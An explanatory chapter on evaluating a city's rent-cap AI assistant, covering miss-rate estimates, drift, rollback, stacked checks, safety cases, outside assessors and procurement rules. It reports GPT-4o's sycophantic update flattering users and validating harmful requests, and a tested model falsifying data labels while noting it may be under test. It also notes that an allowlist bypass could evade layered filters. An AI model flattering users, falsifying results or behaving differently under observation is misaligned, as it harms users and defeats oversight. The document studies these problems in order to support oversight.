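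The detector is still useful to the city. It raises about 28 alarms a day, which one person could read in an hour at two minutes each. A service with a billion replies would get ten million alarms and would need a second filter. If the city added a slower model judge that kept 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, staff would see about 585 alarms a year, roughly one in seven of them real, but would miss nine or ten harmful replies that the detector had caught. The judge would probably help less than this, because the harmless replies that set off the detector tend to look the most harmful, and the judge may flag them too.

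### Estimating what a detector misses

Reading the alarms shows how many are false, but a team has to read unflagged replies as well to find out how many failures the detector missed. If readers check *n* of the *N* unflagged replies at random and find *x* bad ones, the estimated number missed is

$$N \times \frac{x}{n}$$

This works fairly well for common failures. The faithfulness check in an earlier example passed 8,860 of 10,000 live summaries and correctly flagged 160 unfaithful ones. Suppose readers check 1,000 of the passed summaries and find five unfaithful. That suggests the check missed about 44 in total, so its estimated miss rate is 44 out of 204 unfaithful summaries, or 22%. Because the estimate is based on only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%.

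The same method gives very little reassurance about rare harms. If staff read 3,000 unflagged replies and find nothing harmful, by the rule of three there could still be about 990 harmful ones among the rest. A detector that found 95 harmful replies might therefore have caught only 9% of the total. If it missed only five, it caught 95%, but staff would need to read about 446,000 unflagged replies for a 95% chance of seeing one of those five.

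The city can improve its chances of finding harmful replies the detector missed by reading more of the unflagged replies about eviction and more of those that scored just below the detector's threshold, then weighting the results from each group by the group's size. Complaints offer a rougher check. If they lead staff to ten harmful replies and the detector flagged only four, its miss rate is probably much higher than 5%, although complaints overrepresent the harms residents can see.

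### Drift statistics

Drift means a change over time in what people ask or how the system responds. To detect it, the city could track the share of questions about eviction, the average length of replies, and the rates of refusals and alarms. Tracking reply length would have revealed Google's switch to lists of links almost immediately.

Suppose the assistant normally refuses 2% of the 2,700 requests it gets on an average day. That is 54 refusals, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 76 or more (three standard deviations above average) would be unusual. If the rate doubled to 4%, there would be about 108 refusals a day, and the city would notice on the first day. A rise to 2.2% would take about 16 days of data to reach the same three-standard-deviation threshold.

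These statistics can't show whether a change is harmful. For example, a vote on the ordinance will change what residents ask even if the assistant works perfectly. The statistics also miss faults that were there from the start, because the baseline contains them, so an assistant that has always given landlords one clause shows no drift.

Commey recommends running the same automatic checks before release and in production, and investigating any gap between the results. The city could also put a fixed set of 100 questions to the live assistant every night. If those answers get worse, something in the product has changed, even if nobody announced it. If they stay the same while the live failure rate rises, residents are probably asking different questions.

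Averages can hide failures in one group. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested a digital front desk in a financial institution's lobby with 27 questions, each asked in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but for five questions the scores in the best and worst languages differed by at least three points, and the largest difference was nine. The automatic judge labelled some low-scoring answers excellent. This was a small pilot on one system, but it supports comparing the assistant's English and Spanish answers to the same question instead of averaging them.

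### Incident reports and rollback

An incident report helps a team reproduce and fix a discovered failure. Meng's version records the question, answer and language, the limit the answer violated, the test run, the scores, whether a person has reviewed the failure, and whether it has come back after a repair. The city should add the versions of the model, instructions and ordinance. Staff can write a first report within hours, but finding the cause may take days.

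After a repair, the failure becomes a test that every later version must pass. To test for the advice to stop paying rent, the city would need to word the question in many ways, because a fix may work only for the original wording. Meng's pilot doesn't show that this procedure reduces failures. The procedure also covers only problems that somebody has found, which is a reason to report near misses, such as dangerous advice that staff caught before a resident read it.

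Rollback returns users to an earlier version. It can stop a new fault before anyone understands its cause, but only if the team has kept the old version and the provider still offers the old model. If the council has amended the ordinance since that version, the city must also give the old assistant the new text. Rollback doesn't help a tenant who has already stopped paying rent because of bad advice, so staff may have to contact the people who received it.

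### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known rollback of a chatbot, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time but had not added a test for it to the launch process. It released the update because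 the users' response was positive, and later called that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. The model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

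By Sunday, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days. If the city also took five days to withdraw an update that gave harmful advice in one reply out of 100, residents would receive about 135 such replies, or about seven if only 5% of residents had been given the update.

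OpenAI says that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. One of them rewarded the model during training for thumbs-up ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment by the company responsible, and it published no experiment that isolates the cause. Its account of the warnings it ignored is easier to trust because it makes the company look worse.

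Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the mistake, because more users would only have made the favourable result more precise. The test mainly measured whether people liked the answers, and a model that flatters people can do well on that.

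### What monitoring can't see

Users' immediate ratings can miss harm that appears later. A tenant who reads that they can stop paying rent may be relieved and give the answer a thumbs-up, but an eviction notice might arrive six weeks later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company admitting that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The city could ask a sample of consenting residents a month later how they used the advice, and have a housing lawyer review the answers they rated most highly.

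Some harms don't appear in any single transcript. One resident might pass a wrong deadline on to a whole building, and a personalised slant might show only when someone compares the answers different people receive. Legal aid clinics and the housing court could tell the city about cases where the assistant's advice played a part. They would hear about only some of the harm, because a tenant who moved out without a dispute might never contact either.

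Privacy limits all of this. People who ask about eviction may mention an illness, a debt or their immigration status, and may not expect a city employee to read it. Staff can remove names, restrict who sees the transcripts and delete them after a set period. But once the city has deleted the link between a conversation and a person, it can't warn that person about a bad answer. And if people can opt out, and frightened tenants do so more often than others, the remaining sample will make the assistant look safer than it is.

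Outside researchers have even less access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of real conversations. Anthropic collected the data with a privacy-preserving tool and gave the groups only aggregate results to analyse. This protects users and lets outsiders ask questions the company might not have chosen, but the researchers can't read a conversation to check whether the tool classified it correctly.

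## How do separate checks add up to a case for release?

By the time the city is ready to release its assistant, it may have a schema validator, an entailment model, a model judge and a team of readers, each of which misses some errors. Running several checks in a row catches more bad outputs than running one, but usually far fewer than one would expect from their separate miss rates. The city also needs an argument that connects these results to the decision to release.

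### Stacked checks and shared blind spots

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of unfaithful summaries, and staff hold back any summary that at least one check flags. If the checks' errors are independent, only 0.1% (0.1³) of unfaithful summaries will get past all three. Independence means that an unfaithful summary that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

Now suppose 5% of the unfaithful summaries are invisible to all three checks. For example, each check might see only the paragraph around a quotation, when the heading that limits a figure to new leases is on the previous page. To miss 10% overall, each check then has to miss about 5.3% of the other unfaithful summaries. Even if the errors on those are independent, extra checks soon stop helping:

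| Checks in a row | Missed by all, independent errors | Missed by all, 5% shared blind spot |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 5.00% |

With three checks, the city would expect to release one in 1,000 of its unfaithful summaries but would actually release one in 20. Each extra check can also add false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 3% of good summaries, together they wrongly flag between 3% and 9%, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

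To measure the overlap, the city has to run all the checks on the same labelled outputs and record which ones each check misses. Suppose readers have found 200 unfaithful summaries. The entailment model misses 20 of them, the judge misses 14 of those 20, and a trained detector misses 12 of those 14. The share that all three miss is

$$\frac{20}{200}\times\frac{14}{20}\times\frac{12}{14} = 0.10\times0.70\times0.86\approx 6\%$$

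The judge might miss only 10% of unfaithful summaries overall, but it misses 70% of those that get past the entailment model, and the 70% rate is what matters for a second check. The 6% is based on only 12 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

A claim that stacked checks miss only 0.1% is very hard to support. Even if none of the 200 unfaithful summaries had escaped all three checks, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 labelled unfaithful summaries with no joint misses. As with a single judge, these summaries have to come from a random sample, not from the outputs the checks flagged.

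Reading the 12 joint misses is probably the most useful step. If most of them involve a heading outside the paragraph, giving the judge the whole table should help more than adding a fourth check of the same paragraph. Adding more judges may not help much either, since the nine judges in Kohli's study were only about as informative as two independent ones. A schema check adds almost nothing, because nearly every unfaithful summary conforms to the schema.

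How checks share information also matters. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, describe a system for small language models that makes four decisions about each request: whether to accept it, how to handle it, whether the retrieved documents are good enough to answer from, and whether to release the answer. When they stopped the last check from seeing the evidence gathered earlier, the accuracy of its release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, although the checks hadn't changed. This was a controlled test, so the size of the drop may differ in live use.

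Several checks can also amount to one in practice. SAFESHIELD screens incoming requests with a list of harmless patterns, a list of harmful ones and a trained detector. It immediately admits any request that matches the harmless list, whatever the other two checks would have found. If the city treated any question beginning "Please summarise" as harmless, a resident could get a dangerous request past all three checks by starting it with those words.

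### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new and complex behaviour. A city with one narrow assistant has an easier job than OpenAI, which was writing about training its most advanced models. The city can also use the same structure to argue that its assistant is neutral and faithful to its sources.

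The city's case could start with this claim:

> Until the council next amends the draft ordinance, residents can use the website assistant to summarise the three documents and draft letters to the council, in English or Spanish, with acceptably few unfaithful, slanted or harmful replies.

The conditions of use fix the model version, the instructions and the documents. They also rule out web search, memory of earlier conversations and sending anything on a resident's behalf. The argument is that the assistant is fit for release only if it is good enough on all three properties, so a very good result on one can't make up for a poor result on another. Here is the rest of the case, with invented results:

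| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Schema check | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | At most 2% of summaries contain an unsupported claim | Readers find 4 unfaithful summaries in a random 600 from a pilot, so the true rate is plausibly no higher than 1.7% | Supports the branch: every claim comes with a document identifier and a quotation for readers to check | A lawyer finds errors the readers missed |
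| Neutrality | In each language, at least 95% of paired letters are equally helpful, and approval of the summaries differs by at most 0.1 between supporters and opponents of the cap | 6 failures in 300 pairs per language; a gap in approval of 0.03, give or take 0.05 | Irrelevant | Most of the letter readers turn out to support the cap |
| Safety in production | At most 1 reply in 1,000 gives harmful advice | No harmful replies to 3,000 separate questions from the pilot, all read by staff; a staged release with a tested rollback | Supports a small part: the website can always read the risk flag, though the flag may be wrong | Residents start asking different questions after the vote |

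The city could add schema fields for arguments on each side, but passing the schema check would guarantee only that both fields were filled in. The check is instead the main evidence that the website can display every reply. A format that leaves out necessary values can even weaken the safety branch, as when the flag has no value for "urgent".

At a million questions a year, the safety limit still allows 1,000 harmful replies, so much depends on what "acceptably" means. No test can determine whether that number is acceptable, so a named official should have to accept or refuse it. The official might well refuse, and the city could then send all questions about eviction and withholding rent to staff. That would become a new condition of use, and the city would have to test whether the assistant recognises such questions.

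A defeater is a finding that would remove the support for a claim. Some defeaters show that the claim is false, as 30 unfaithful summaries in the next 600 would. Others leave the claim open but show that the evidence for it was weak. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had this second problem when it tested OpenAI's model Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41–51% of samples included a remark that Astra might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days with the model. Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. A city that lists its defeaters before testing is less likely to dismiss them afterwards.

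### Who produces the evidence

The team that built the assistant knows it best, but also wants to release it. In November 2025, OpenAI said it uses outside assessors partly to protect against "self-confirmation." How much they protect against it depends on what they can examine and what they can publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says evaluators must, among other things, be experts in how tests go wrong and hold no equity in the company. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions, according to the publication terms quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

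A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes other terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
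|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts, and safety case documents |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, and findings known only from staff conversations that OpenAI won't formally confirm | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
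| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether it considers a redaction justified | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access too. Transluce says its access isn't comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the pledge and that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the terms may improve.

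Redactions can weaken even a high-access assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers outside the company can't check those conclusions against most of that evidence. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it announced in October. A UK parliamentary committee then wrote to the company about the redactions. Replying for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined to supply the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

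That judgement is still worth more than the company's own, because METR has shown that it will disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Assessors also need to see the procedures around a model, as well as the finished model itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on these procedures, including whether monitoring covers every use and how the company responds to what it finds. An outside reviewer for the city should therefore test the rollback and follow a few complaints through to the end, as well as read summaries.

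The city can't learn from any of this work whether its assistant reports the rent figure correctly, because the assessments concern deception, sabotage and the speed of AI research. It has to arrange its own outside review. It could ask a university to draw the sample, and ask supporters and opponents of the cap to nominate equal numbers of readers. It should let these reviewers publish without its approval. The city has good reason to redact transcripts to protect residents' privacy, but it would find it harder than an AI developer to justify withholding anything else, because it has far fewer trade secrets.

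### What buyers and the law accept

US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-26-04 when they buy language models. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued it as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It carries out an executive order with two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The memorandum doesn't bind cities, but it shows what a very large buyer will accept as evidence.

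An agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the product's training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

The agency may also request the results and methods of tests for bias, including tests with paired political prompts, but it doesn't have to. A vendor can therefore meet the minimum without measuring political slant. Any test scores on the card could all be for mathematics and coding. User reports are evidence about real outputs, but they have the same limits as residents' complaints to the city.

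The neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", but developers are specifically required not to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements in outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A model can pick up an unintended slant from its training data. Evidence about a developer's intentions would not reveal this slant. A test of outputs would, but it would not show who, if anyone, was responsible.

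The rule can reasonably be defended because researchers disagree about which outputs count as neutral, and a government that set its own numerical test could impose its own politics. A duty not to add a hidden slant avoids some of that danger, and agencies can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But an agency that wants to know how its assistant answers political questions still has to test the answers.

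The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which took effect on 8 May, goes much further. Under its contract clause, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint in its default behaviour. This covers unintended slant, although another part of the clause refers to intention when it bars partisan framing in answers to general questions. The guidance requires testing for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before deployment. The contractor must also run documented bias tests, using paired prompts where feasible, repeat its compliance check every year and give notice of changes likely to affect neutrality. If the contractor fails to fix a violation, the department can withhold payment.

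This is much better evidence about outputs, but the contractor still produces most of it and has to hand over summary results only if asked. The clause sets no pass mark for neutrality, no minimum number of prompts and no limit on a judge's error rates. The guidance also leaves out national security systems and, for now, the department's management and operating contracts. The city could borrow the clause and fill in the missing numbers from its own case.

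The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires testing and monitoring that resemble parts of a safety case, though mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must define metrics and probability thresholds that suit a high-risk system's purpose, then test the system against them before release. After release, they must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, providers assess their own compliance without an outside body.

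The Act originally applied most of its duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for the uses it lists as high-risk. Providers should check which date applies to their system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including adversarial testing and incident reporting.

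A city in the EU would probably find that its rent-cap assistant isn't high-risk under the Act, because it explains documents and doesn't decide who gets housing or benefits. The city's main duty would then be to tell residents that they are dealing with an AI system. Complying with the Act may therefore require no evidence that the summaries are faithful or even-handed. The assistant could be classified as high-risk if the city meant it to influence how people vote in a referendum on the cap.

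### The objection that safety cases become paperwork

A team that has to produce a document before release may look for evidence that supports the release and stop when the document is full. This has happened in aviation, which has far more experience with safety cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had become essentially a paperwork exercise, weakened by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The city would make the same mistake if it assumed the assistant was fine because the pilot project went well, then collected test results to support that assumption.

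Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument gives critics something definite to attack. If the city writes that its 3,000 pilot questions resemble the ones residents will ask after the vote, a tenants' adviser can point out that they don't. An announcement that the assistant "passed extensive testing" gives the adviser no specific assumption to question. METR offered this kind of criticism in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear, and identified places that needed more analysis.

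Another objection is cost, since a small city can't afford months of analysis for every tool. The Department of Energy scales its impact assessments to the risk, so low- and moderate-impact systems need less work. An assistant that only finds the page number of a clause in the ordinance might need a one-page case, while one that answers questions about eviction needs the full version.

Neither reply helps if the city will release the assistant whatever the document contains. The city can reduce that risk by fixing the thresholds before it sees any results, paying someone to write the case against release, and giving the decision to an official who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. It should also record what it does after finding each defeater. If readers find 30 unfaithful summaries in the next 600 and the city keeps the assistant online unchanged, it wasn't basing the release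 decision on the safety case.
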